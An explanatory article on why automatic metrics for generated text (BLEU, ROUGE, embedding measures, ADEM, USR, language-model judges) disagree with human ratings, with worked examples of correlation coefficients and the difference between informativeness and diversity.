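# Why automatic scores of generated text disagree with human judgement, and how informativeness differs from diversity

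## How generated text is scored, and the terms needed to compare scores

Natural language generation is the area of computer science that studies programs that write text, such as translation systems, summarisers and chatbots. A chatbot receives a text, the prompt, and produces another, the reply. In papers, the prompt is also called the source, query, message or context, and the reply is also called the response, target or output. In formulas, S stands for the prompt and T for the reply.

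A person asked "What did you do at the weekend?" could answer "I went hiking with my sister", "Not much, I had a cold", or "Finally fixed the bike". All three are good replies, but no two share any word except "I". The question has thousands of right answers, so replies can't be checked against an answer key as a sum can, which makes it hard to tell whether one chatbot replies better than another.

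### Metrics and judges

Researchers can score generated text with human ratings or automatic metrics. For human ratings, people read the prompt and the reply, then rate the reply on a scale or choose the better of two replies. An automatic metric is a program that computes a score. The oldest metrics compare the reply with a reference, which is a reply that a person wrote to the same prompt, and most of them count shared n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "I went swimming with my brother" contains six 1-grams, or unigrams, and five 2-grams, or bigrams: "I went", "went swimming", "swimming with", "with my" and "my brother". If the reference is "I went hiking with my sister", two of those five bigrams match. Some newer metrics use a trained model, often one fitted to human ratings, and others use a large language model instructed to judge the text.

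The case for automatic metrics has always been speed. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), pointed out that human evaluation of machine translation could take weeks or months and used labour that could not be reused, while developers needed to see the effect of changes they made every day. They proposed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", as a stand-in for skilled judges when somebody needs a quick or frequent check. It is still the best-known metric of its kind. Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020), in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, describe the same bottleneck, noting that a team that waited a few days for human results after every small change would make little progress. In work on conversation, the cost of human evaluation limits how many experiments researchers can run, including searches for good training settings, according to Galetzka,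 Beyer and Schlangen (2023) in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*.

Developers usually try many versions, use an automatic metric to discard most of them, and have people judge the few that remain, if they use human judges at all. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them and human evaluation in well under two thirds. If the metric gives worse versions higher scores, the better ones are discarded before people can judge them.

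*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) calls human evaluation the de facto standard of the field. One reason is that people are the ones who will read the text. Another is that when nobody can list all the good replies in advance, somebody has to read the conversation and judge whether the reply fits. People did this far better than the metrics available in 2021, according to *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which records a meeting of dialogue researchers that the US National Science Foundation sponsored.

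But human judgement depends on what the researcher asks and on who answers. In the BLEU paper, Papineni and colleagues had two groups rate English translations of the same Chinese sentences from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Three of the translators were machines and two were people, one a native speaker of English and the other a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, rated the native speaker's translations significantly higher than the other person's. Ten native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years could compare the translations with the original, and their ratings of the two human translators did not differ significantly at the 95% confidence level. Papineni and colleagues suggest that the bilingual judges paid more attention to whether the meaning had come across. The two groups were in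 effect judging different things, so their ratings could differ without either group being wrong.

Human scores also depend on who the judges are and how the question is worded. Mehri and colleagues cite evidence that changing a question's phrasing alters how well a study can tell systems apart, that trained experts agree with one another more than crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) do, and that the same judge may give different scores in a different mood. Researchers have also asked about the same quality under the names "fluency", "readability" and "grammaticality". *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) points out that in machine translation, the choice of judges and procedure can even change which system ranks first. A metric that agrees with "human judgement" therefore agrees with particular people's answers to a particular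 question, and may well disagree with another panel's.

### Measuring agreement

To find out how good a metric is, researchers score the same texts both ways and compute a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1. A value of +1 means perfect agreement of whatever kind the coefficient measures, −1 means perfect reversal, and values near 0 mean that the metric is of little use as a guide to the human scores. Three coefficients are in common use, and they do not measure the same thing. Suppose that judges rate five replies from 1 to 5 and a metric scores the same five from 0 to 100:

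| Reply | Human rating | Human rank | Metric score | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The metric puts B above A and D above C, and otherwise agrees with the judges.

Kendall's τ looks at pairs. Five replies make ten pairs, and metric and judges order eight of them the same way and two of them (A with B, C with D) the opposite way. The coefficient is the difference between those counts divided by the number of pairs:

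τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Spearman's ρ looks at how far each reply moves between the two rankings. Here four replies move by one place and E stays put, so the squared differences in rank, d², add up to 4. With n replies and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Pearson's r ignores ranks and works with the scores themselves. It measures how close the points would lie to a straight line if one plotted the metric's scores (y) against the human ratings (x), where x̄ and ȳ are the averages:

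r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 65 / √(10 × 650) ≈ 0.81

Suppose the metric gives B a score of 95 instead of 35. The order of the replies doesn't change, so τ and ρ stay the same, but that one reply lowers Pearson's r to about 0.54. Sai and colleagues warn of this sensitivity to outliers. They also warn that r can be below 1 even when the metric and people agree perfectly on the order, if the relation between their scores is a curve. The rank coefficients, by contrast, ignore the size of differences. If the metric had scored C at 19.9 and D at 20, a meaningless difference, τ and ρ would count the swap just as heavily as before. Such near-ties are common when researchers compare whole systems, so the organisers of the main yearly competition for translation metrics switched to Pearson for system comparisons in 2014.

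None of the three coefficients depends on the overall level of the scores. Subtracting twenty points from every reply's score would leave them all unchanged, so a high coefficient is no evidence that any particular score is right.

Sample size also matters. Sai and colleagues remark that a correlation of 0.7 could easily be luck with five samples, but not with 500. The five replies in the example above can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those orders give a ρ of 0.8 or more against the judges' ranking, so a program that shuffled the replies at random would do at least as well as this metric about one time in fifteen.

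The choice of coefficient affects how metrics rank against each other, and so does the way the scores are grouped. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 metrics with six collections of human scores. It computed the agreement in twelve ways, combining the three coefficients with four ways of grouping the scores (over single replies, say, or over the average scores of whole systems). On the summarisation data, which it examined first, no two of the twelve ranked the metrics the same way, and the choice of grouping made more difference than the choice of coefficient. The other collections gave similar results. A statement that some metric "correlates at 0.6 with human judgement" is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which coefficient the researchers used, how they grouped the scores, and whom they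 asked for judgements.

### One reply and many

Relevance and informativeness are qualities of a single prompt and its reply, so judging them requires only S and T. A reply is relevant if its meaning has to do with the prompt. It is informative to the extent that it addresses the prompt and adds to it. If somebody asks "Did you go out at the weekend?", the answer "Yes" is relevant but tells the other person very little. Paul Grice's maxims of conversation (1975), on which Galetzka and colleagues build their survey, also separate the two qualities. They place "Be relevant" in one category and, in another, the rule that a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires.

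Diversity, by contrast, is how much a program's replies differ from one another. A single reply, such as "I went hiking with my sister", is therefore neither diverse nor lacking in diversity on its own.

What makes the two easy to confuse is the bland reply, a safe reply such as "I don't know" that would fit almost any prompt. Galetzka and colleagues turn that description into a formula. Let f(T, S) be the probability that a model assigns to the reply T after the prompt S. Take a number of other prompts S′ at random, and average the ratio

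f(T, S) / f(T, S′)

over all of them. For a bland reply the ratio stays near 1, because the reply is about as likely after one prompt as after another. For a specific reply it is large. If "Twenty-five" has a probability of 0.01 after "How old are you?" and 0.0001 after a typical other prompt (invented figures), its ratio is 100. One bland reply is a failure of informativeness. A program that gives the same bland reply to everybody also has no diversity, and an observer who sees only such programs could be forgiven for thinking that there is a single fault to cure.

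The neural chat models of about 2015 were programs of just this sort. They were sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read a prompt and then write a reply word by word. Researchers trained them on millions of real exchanges to make the recorded reply as probable as possible given its prompt, and in use the program searched for the most probable reply it could find:

T̂ = arg max p(T|S), that is, the T for which p(T|S) is greatest

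In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and asked it "what is your name?" The top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91 (closer to zero is more probable). Other candidates included "My name is Robert", at −1.55, and "My name is John", at −1.58.

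This follows from the rule. Suppose a hundred people answer the question, and ninety-seven give their names, all different, while three say "I don't know". The most common answer is "I don't know". Probability is split among the many specific replies, so a bland reply can be more probable than any one of them. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) say in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* that such training favours replies that average out the training data.

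There is good evidence that the rule is at fault, since Li and colleagues changed only how the program chose a reply, not how it was trained, and got noticeably more varied output. But the rule may not be the whole explanation. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, list it as one of four causes. The others are that the models contain too little built-in variability, that the prompt has too little influence on the reply as the words accumulate, and that the network puts too much probability on its first choice of word. Jiang and de Rijke proposed the last cause themselves and had not yet tested a remedy for it.

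To say how varied a program's replies are, one needs a number, and the standard one is entropy, written H. It measures the average uncertainty of a random choice in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is more predictable, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Similarly, a chatbot that chooses evenly among four replies has an entropy of 2 bits. One that says "I don't know" 97% of the time and each of three other replies 1% of the time has about 0.24 bits.

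The formula uses only probabilities, so it can't measure whether replies are informative. Zhang and colleagues give an example of replies that are diverse but uninformative: "I don't know", "I haven't a clue", "I couldn't tell you" and "I haven't the foggiest". A chatbot that chose among these with equal probability would score 2 bits, the same as one that chose with equal probability among four real accounts of a weekend. A measure that distinguishes the two chatbots has to take the prompt into account as well. Mutual information does this by measuring how much knowing the reply reduces uncertainty about the prompt.

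## Why comparing a reply with a reference fails when many replies are good

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) shows how comparing a reply with a reference can go wrong. In its example, two friends are deciding how to spend the evening, and one suggests seeing a film. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", while a chatbot replies "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Most people would accept either answer, but they share no words, so the chatbot's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

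### How BLEU scores a reply

BLEU starts from precision, the share of words in the system's output that also occur in the reference. Papineni and colleagues showed that plain precision is easy to inflate, using the translation "the the the the the the the". If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", all seven words occur in it, so the precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each word's matches to the number of times the word occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice, so the precision falls to 2/7. With several references, the limit is the word's highest count in any one of them.

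The program does the same with longer n-grams, and adds up the counts over the whole test set before it divides:

pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches in all replies) / (n-grams in all replies)

Single-word matches mostly reflect content, while longer matches reflect word order and fluency. Papineni and colleagues compared two translations of a Chinese sentence with three references. The good translation shared 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 bigrams with the references. The poor one shared 8 of its 14 words, but only 1 of its 13 bigrams.

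Precision falls quickly as n grows, so BLEU combines the values with a geometric mean, in which halving any one of them has the same effect. That leaves the problem of very short texts. A "translation" that consisted only of the words "of the" would have perfect precision against any reference that contains them in that order. To prevent this, BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the total length of the system's text and r that of the references (where there are several, the one closest in length), then

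BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The standard version uses N = 4. Scores range from 0 to 1, but even good human translators score far below 1. In the original experiment, the native English speaker scored 0.26 against two references.

Now suppose that a second chatbot answers the film suggestion with "I don't know what to do". Two of its six words, "I" and "do", occur in the nine-word reference, so

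BLEU-1 = e^(1 − 9/6) × 2/6 ≈ 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20

The evasive reply scores 0.20, and the sensible one about Turing scores 0. BLEU-2 would give both of them 0, because neither shares a bigram with the reference and a geometric mean is 0 if any of its terms is 0. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare over a test set of reasonable size. It is the usual result for a single line of chat, so programs that score single replies tend to use smoothing, which adds a small constant to the counts.

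### Subsequences, synonyms and word vectors

ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. The version that Liu and colleagues tested, ROUGE-L, uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. For "I don't know what to do" and the reference, this is "I … do", which has length 2. The precision is therefore 2/6, and the recall (the share of the reference that the reply covers) is 2/9. Their harmonic mean, with equal weights, is 4/15, or about 0.27. The Turing reply again scores 0.

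METEOR, another translation metric, pairs the words of the two texts before it computes precision and recall. It pairs identical words first, then synonyms, words with the same stem, and paraphrases, so "film" can match "movie".

Word embeddings take this further. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a program assigns to a word on the basis of the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

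cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Liu and colleagues tested three metrics of this kind:

- Greedy matching finds, for each word of the reference, the most similar word in the reply, and averages those similarities. It then does the same from the reply to the reference, and averages the two results.
- Embedding average takes the mean of all the word vectors in each text, and computes the cosine between the two means.
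- Vector extrema takes, in each dimension, the value furthest from zero among the words of the text. For two words with the vectors (0.9, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.8), the extrema are (0.9, −0.8), where the mean would be (0.55, −0.45). Common words tend to have values near zero because they occur in all sorts of contexts, so this method gives more weight to the distinctive ones.

All of these help when a good reply says the same thing as the reference in other words. They help little with the film example, where one speaker turns the suggestion down and the other accepts it. Both replies are good, but no list of synonyms will make a refusal match an acceptance, and it shouldn't, because they mean different things.

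### Why a vague reply can score best

Test sets for conversation usually contain one reference per prompt, which is the reply the other person happened to give. For the system, that reply is a random draw from all those the person might have given. To score well, the system should therefore produce a reply that resembles the whole range of likely replies, whether or not anyone would want to read it.

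Suppose five people each answer the question "What did you do at the weekend?" in five words, and one of the answers becomes the reference. Because the answers are equally long, the brevity penalty is 1, and BLEU-1 is the share of words that match the reference. The table gives each answer's average score against the other four, and a vague reply's average score against all five.

| Reply | Average BLEU-1 |
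|---|---|
| I went hiking with Anna | 0.20 |
| I had a terrible cold | 0.25 |
| I went to a wedding | 0.30 |
| I had to work late | 0.25 |
| We finally fixed the bike | 0.00 |
| *I went to a thing* | 0.40 |

The vague reply wins because it consists almost entirely of words that many answers contain. (The comparison leaves out the case in which a specific answer happens to be the reference itself. With five answers that would be a real piece of luck to count on, but with thousands it hardly ever happens.)

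With vectors, the result is more general. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the vectors of n valid replies, each of length 1 and each equally likely to be the reference, and let m be their average. A reply with the vector u, also of length 1, has an expected cosine similarity of

(u·v₁ + … + u·vₙ) / n = u·m

This is largest when u points in the same direction as m, so the best-scoring reply is the average one. If the valid replies have nothing in common, so that their vectors are all at right angles, a system that picks one of them has an expected score of 1/n, while the average direction has 1/√n. For a hundred valid replies, these scores are 0.01 and 0.10. Perhaps no sentence lies exactly in the average direction, but one made of words that fit many different answers is probably closer to it than an account of a wedding is.

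The more good answers a question has, the more a system can raise its score by being vague. The neural chat models of about 2015 already tended to give bland replies, and scoring them against a reference could hide this fault or even reward it.

### What Liu and colleagues measured

How badly this matters in practice is a question for experiment. Liu and colleagues took 20 prompts from casual exchanges on Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of conversations in which people help one another with technical problems. Each prompt had five replies. One was a line picked at random from elsewhere in the data, and another was written by a person for the purpose. Three came from systems:

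- a search program that retrieved an existing reply by comparing words, giving more weight to rare ones (TF-IDF);
- the Dual Encoder, a pair of neural networks that chose the existing reply most likely to fit the prompt;
- HRED, a neural network that read the conversation turn by turn and wrote a new reply.

Twenty-five volunteers from a university computer science department rated the replies from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed poorly with the others. The researchers didn't ask about informativeness because they thought it isn't necessarily important on Twitter and seemed to go together with appropriateness in the Ubuntu conversations. The human scores in this study therefore measure whether a reply is appropriate, which bland replies often are.

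The table gives Spearman's ρ between each metric and the average human rating, over 100 replies from each source.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
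| One half of the judges against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On the Ubuntu conversations, no metric correlated significantly with human judgement. Liu and colleagues suggest that the right answers contain specific technical words the systems seldom produced, and that the range of possible answers may be even wider than on Twitter.

The last row shows that unreliable human ratings don't explain the metrics' poor results. When the researchers split the judges at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings agreed almost perfectly. Individual judges agreed less well (the median of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.55), but averaging over a dozen people removes most of that noise. The replies also ranged from random lines to human answers, which helped the judges agree by making good replies easy to tell from bad ones, but the metrics scored the same replies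 and still did poorly.

BLEU-2 did best, with a correlation of 0.36, but with 100 replies the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5, and those replies answered only 20 prompts. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above 0.000000001. Any differences among the rest came from the smoothing constant, which let shorter matches contribute slightly to the score. Liu and colleagues describe BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 as noisy, scaled versions of BLEU-2, and advise anyone who insists on using BLEU for dialogue to count nothing longer than bigrams.

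Part of BLEU-2's agreement with people depended on words that carry little meaning. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words such as "the" from the Twitter replies, its ρ fell from 0.36 to 0.20. The scores also depended on length. Replies within about six words of the reference's length had an average BLEU-1 of 0.17, while those that differed by more had 0.10. BLEU-2 and METEOR also dropped significantly. The judges rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57 on average. A system could therefore raise its score by writing replies of typical length, even if the judges found them no better.

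In one of the failures, embedding metrics gave a high score to a reply that the judges scored low. A Twitter user writes about feeling sadder than ever before, a friend asks why, and the user wonders whether the friend really wants to hear the story. In the reference, the friend has all day to listen. The proposed reply was "i know, i 'm just so happy for you". Liu and colleagues attribute its high score to the frequent word "I" and to the closeness of the embeddings of "happy" and "welcome", which is in the reference. They conclude that such metrics measure roughly whether a reply is on the same topic as the reference.

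Before the survey, the researchers had used the embedding metrics to compare systems on the full test sets. On the Ubuntu data, the embedding average was 0.650 for the Dual Encoder and 0.571 for the better of two simple search programs, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.003. Intervals this narrow mean that another sample of replies would give much the same averages, so the Dual Encoder's higher score is unlikely to be due to chance. They are no evidence that a higher score means better replies, and on the same kind of conversation the metric's correlation with human ratings was −0.14.

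### Averaging, and adding references

Papineni and colleagues, who introduced BLEU, anticipated this sort of criticism. They wrote that the metric only needs to match human judgement when averaged over a test set, whereas Liu and colleagues tested it on single replies. A translator who writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia" loses most of the longer matches, even though the wording is correct. Over hundreds of sentences, such losses should affect all systems equally and cancel out.

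Averaging over more replies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove bias. If one chatbot is vaguer than another, and vague replies share more words with a typical reference, the error has the same direction in every batch of replies, so more data makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

*deltaBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) directly tested averaging over replies. Crowdworkers rated the replies of seven systems to 2,114 Twitter prompts. Most of the systems were translation programs adapted to "translate" a message into a reply, and one gave random replies. The researchers then tested whether the difference in BLEU between two systems on a block of 100 replies followed the difference in human ratings. With one reference per prompt, Spearman's ρ was 0.26. This can't be compared directly with Liu and colleagues' 0.36, which comes from other systems and single replies, but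 it shows that averaging over 100 replies was not enough to make BLEU a good guide to human ratings.

Using more references gives a good reply a better chance of resembling one of them. Translators can supply several versions of a sentence, but extra references are harder to get for conversation. A recorded exchange contains only one reply to each message, and the longer a conversation is, the less likely it is to occur elsewhere with a different reply. Galley and colleagues also doubt that hired writers can supply the missing replies for a task as subjective as chat. They searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for ones that resembled each test exchange, took up to 15 replies from them, and paid five crowdworkers to rate how well each reply fitted its new prompt.

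The borrowed replies varied in how well they fitted. In one test exchange, somebody remarks how frightening thunder sounds outdoors, and a friend answers "play in the rain". The recorded reply, about loving the sound of thunder, scored 0.9 on a scale from −1 to +1. Among the borrowed replies, "I'm scared of the thunder" scored 0.5, and "Ohh I love that song", from an exchange about music, scored −0.2.

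Ordinary BLEU treats all of these as equally good. Galley and colleagues' metric, deltaBLEU, weights each match by the rating of the reference in which it occurs. For each n-gram g in the reply, let w(g) be the highest rating among the references that contain g (or 0 if none does), and let w* be the highest rating of any reference for that prompt. Leaving aside repeated words, the precision becomes

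pₙ = Σ w(g) / Σ w*

with both sums running over all n-grams in the replies. If every rating is 1, this is the same as BLEU.

Suppose a system answers "play in the rain" with "I love that song". All four words occur in one of the references, so BLEU's single-word precision is 4/4. In deltaBLEU, "I" and "love" count 0.9 each, because they also occur in the reply about thunder, while "that" and "song" count −0.2 each. DeltaBLEU's single-word precision is therefore (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2) / (4 × 0.9), or about 0.39.

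The ratings made a clear difference:

| References used | BLEU | deltaBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Only those rated 0.6 or higher | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Adding well-rated references helped both BLEU and deltaBLEU. Adding the rest lowered BLEU's correlation with human judgement slightly and raised deltaBLEU's, since a match with a bad reply is useful if the metric takes the reply's low rating into account.

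A correlation of 0.48 over blocks of 100 replies is still only moderate, and reaching it took more than 150,000 human judgements. Each of the 2,114 prompts had fifteen candidates, and each candidate had five ratings. The ratings can be reused for any number of systems, but only on the same prompts, and a good reply that resembles none of the fifteen candidates still scores close to 0. Liu and colleagues judged that such annotation was often infeasible, and that word-matching metrics would need too many references to identify a reasonable reply. Researchers nevertheless kept using BLEU with a single reference for dialogue, sometimes to measure relevance.

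### Translation, where there are fewer right answers

BLEU's reputation comes from translation, where the source text fixes what the output should say and translators mostly differ in how they say it. Papineni and colleagues reported Pearson correlations of 0.99 with their monolingual judges and 0.96 with their bilingual ones. Those figures come from only five translators, some human and some machine, and a metric that only separated the people from the much weaker machines would already have had a high correlation. Papineni and colleagues also tried keeping just one of the four references for each text, chosen at random, and BLEU ranked the five translators in the same order. That would be surprising in open conversation, and it fits the idea that how well comparison with a reference works depends on the number of valid outputs.

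Adding references also raises the score. One human translator scored 0.26 on BLEU with two references and 0.35 with four, so scores from test sets with different numbers of references aren't comparable.

Modern translation systems are much harder to tell apart than those of 2002. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, compares metrics with human scores on the latest systems. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprints the 2026 results below, which are averages over eight translation directions. The single-passage column gives a Pearson correlation computed on differences between translations. The whole-system column gives roughly the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people do, with partial credit where the human result is uncertain.

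| Metric | Type | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | BLEU on fragments of words | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| chrF | overlap of character sequences | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | embeddings that depend on context | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| COMET22 | trained on human ratings | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| xCOMET XXL | trained on human ratings | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | language-model judge, no reference | 0.74 | 0.92 |

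A version of BLEU ranked whole systems slightly better than three metrics designed to replace it, and came fairly close to the language-model judge. On single passages, the judge did far better. A year earlier, however, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models were strong on whole systems but weaker than reference-based metrics on single passages.

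BLEU's good result calls for some caution. According to WMT26 (2026), the references were human translations, machine translations that a person had corrected, or uncorrected machine translations, depending on the language pair. Overlap with a machine-translated reference may partly measure how similarly two machines write.

Smaller tests from 2026 are less favourable to BLEU. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, de Gibert and de Gibert (2026) had one person per direction rank three systems' translations of 100 sentences, then counted how often each metric picked the translation that person had ranked higher of two. From Spanish into Esperanto, BLEU did so 52% of the time, close to chance, and MetricX, a trained metric, 66%. From Esperanto into Spanish, BLEU did so 67% of the time and MetricX 71%. Neither MetricX nor COMET, which did about as well, was trained on human ratings of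 Esperanto.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports that for English into Hausa, a West African language, people preferred GPT-4o to Claude, with average scores of 4.46 and 4.19, but Claude had the higher BLEU score. The BLEU ranking was also the reverse of the human one for Fongbe, a language of Benin, but people scored GPT-4o 1.05 and Claude 1.03, so the order hardly mattered. The size of the BLEU gap was misleading there, since Claude scored 4.97 and GPT-4o 1.87 although people found the two equally bad.

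Literary translation is closer to conversation, because a translator has to choose how much of an image or allusion to explain, and readers can reasonably prefer different choices. In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026), eight language models translated 500 passages of the classical Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* into Japanese, and sixteen students and professors rated the results. Kendall's τ between BLEU's ranking of the models and the human ranking was below 0.1. It was still low, between 0.21 and 0.36, for the newer methods, xCOMET and two language-model judges, and all of them did very poorly on single passages.

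The published Japanese translation that served as the reference had an average rating of 4.27, against 3.89 for the best model. Human references no longer usually have such an advantage. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines the WMT campaigns in which experts marked errors in the human references as well as in the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs, but in 2024 it ranked first for none of the three. Over the whole period, between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one error, depending on the pair.

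When a system's translation is better than the reference, some of its improvements count as mismatches. Errors in a reference can also change which system scores higher. Kim and colleagues added various kinds of error to references and checked how the scores of eight metrics changed. The metrics were least reliable when names were changed, as when "Pablo Picasso" replaced the name of the painter Vicente Siso. In a comparison of nine translation systems, this kind of error reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

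## How trained metrics and language-model judges depart from people

To avoid the weaknesses of comparing a reply with a reference, researchers have built metrics that use models to assess the reply itself, with or without a reference. These metrics usually agree with people better than BLEU does, but they make errors that a single correlation with human ratings can hide.

### Three designs

ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model) was an early metric that learned directly from human ratings. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers rate 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations for appropriateness. The replies came from people and the three kinds of system that Liu and colleagues had tested.

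ADEM reads the prompt, a reference and the reply. A neural network, which the researchers had first trained to continue Twitter conversations, turns each text into a vector: s for the prompt, r for the reference and t for the reply. The score is

score = (sᵀMt + rᵀNt − α) / β

M and N are matrices that transform the reply's vector before ADEM compares it with the other two. The constants α and β bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. Training adjusts M and N to minimize the squared difference between the score and the human rating.

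On 616 replies to new prompts, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. A version of ADEM that used only the prompt and the reply still reached 0.37, so much of ADEM's agreement with people came from information that BLEU doesn't use.

Squared error penalizes large mistakes heavily, so the safest prediction is near the average rating. In one conversation, someone asks whether the oysters were worth the wait. The human score was 5 for "they were!" and 3 for "i'm not sure. i just don't know what to do with it." ADEM gave them 3.1 and 3.4, which put the evasive reply ahead. Lowe and colleagues also warned that people often rate generic replies as highly appropriate, and a model that predicts those ratings will do the same.

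Mehri and Eskenazi's *USR* (2020) introduced a metric that scores a reply without comparing it to a reference. Its inputs are the prompt, the reply and, in their experiments, a fact the speaker was supposed to use. It computes two kinds of score with RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words. For the first, it hides each word of the reply in turn and calculates how probable that word is, given the prompt and the rest of the reply, so unnatural wording gets a low score.

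For the other, the researchers trained RoBERTa to tell the real reply to a prompt from a reply picked at random. The score is the probability that the reply is the real one. If half the training examples are real, an ideal classifier returns

P = p(T|S) / (p(T|S) + p(T))

where p(T) is how common the reply is over all prompts. For "Twenty-five" after "How old are you?", with the earlier probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, P is about 0.99. For a bland reply the two probabilities are nearly equal, so P is close to 0.5. Mehri and Eskenazi expected bland replies to score below specific, relevant ones for this reason, and the classifier does respond to informativeness in a way that BLEU can't.

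The correlation between the classifier's score and ratings of how interesting a reply was depended on the data. It was 0.49 on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about interesting facts, and 0.26 on PersonaChat, in which each speaker plays an assigned character.

USR combines its scores into one number using weights fitted to human ratings. Its agreement with human ratings of overall quality was 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.47 on PersonaChat, compared with 0.32 and 0.17 for BERTScore. BERTScore, a popular embedding metric, pairs up the words of the reply and the reference much as greedy matching does. Its vectors come from the language model BERT and depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" has different vectors beside "river" and "loan".

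The third design is the language-model judge. It receives an instruction, a definition of the quality to assess, the prompt and the reply, and it writes a score. Researchers needn't collect any ratings to train it, because it is a general-purpose model that already follows instructions. G-Eval, which Yang Liu and others introduced in 2023, is the best-known early example. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, describe how methods of this kind use the probability P(v) that the model assigns to each possible score v:

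score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

Suppose the model gives one reply a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.3. For another reply, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Both replies would get a 4 if the model wrote down the most probable score, but weighting each score by its probability gives 4.2 for the first and 3.8 for the second.

Other judges write an analysis before they give a score. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 do this for news summaries, and its average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.52. Language-model judges have since replaced metrics like ADEM and USR in most new work. Yang and colleagues found these judges in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025.

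### When a shortcut stops working

A metric can agree with people without measuring what they care about. For example, three chatbots' replies might average 5, 10 and 15 words and get human ratings of 2, 3 and 4, because the better chatbots have more to say. A program that only counts words would rank them in the same order as people do. But if a fourth chatbot rambled for 20 words and people rated it 1, the program would rank it first.

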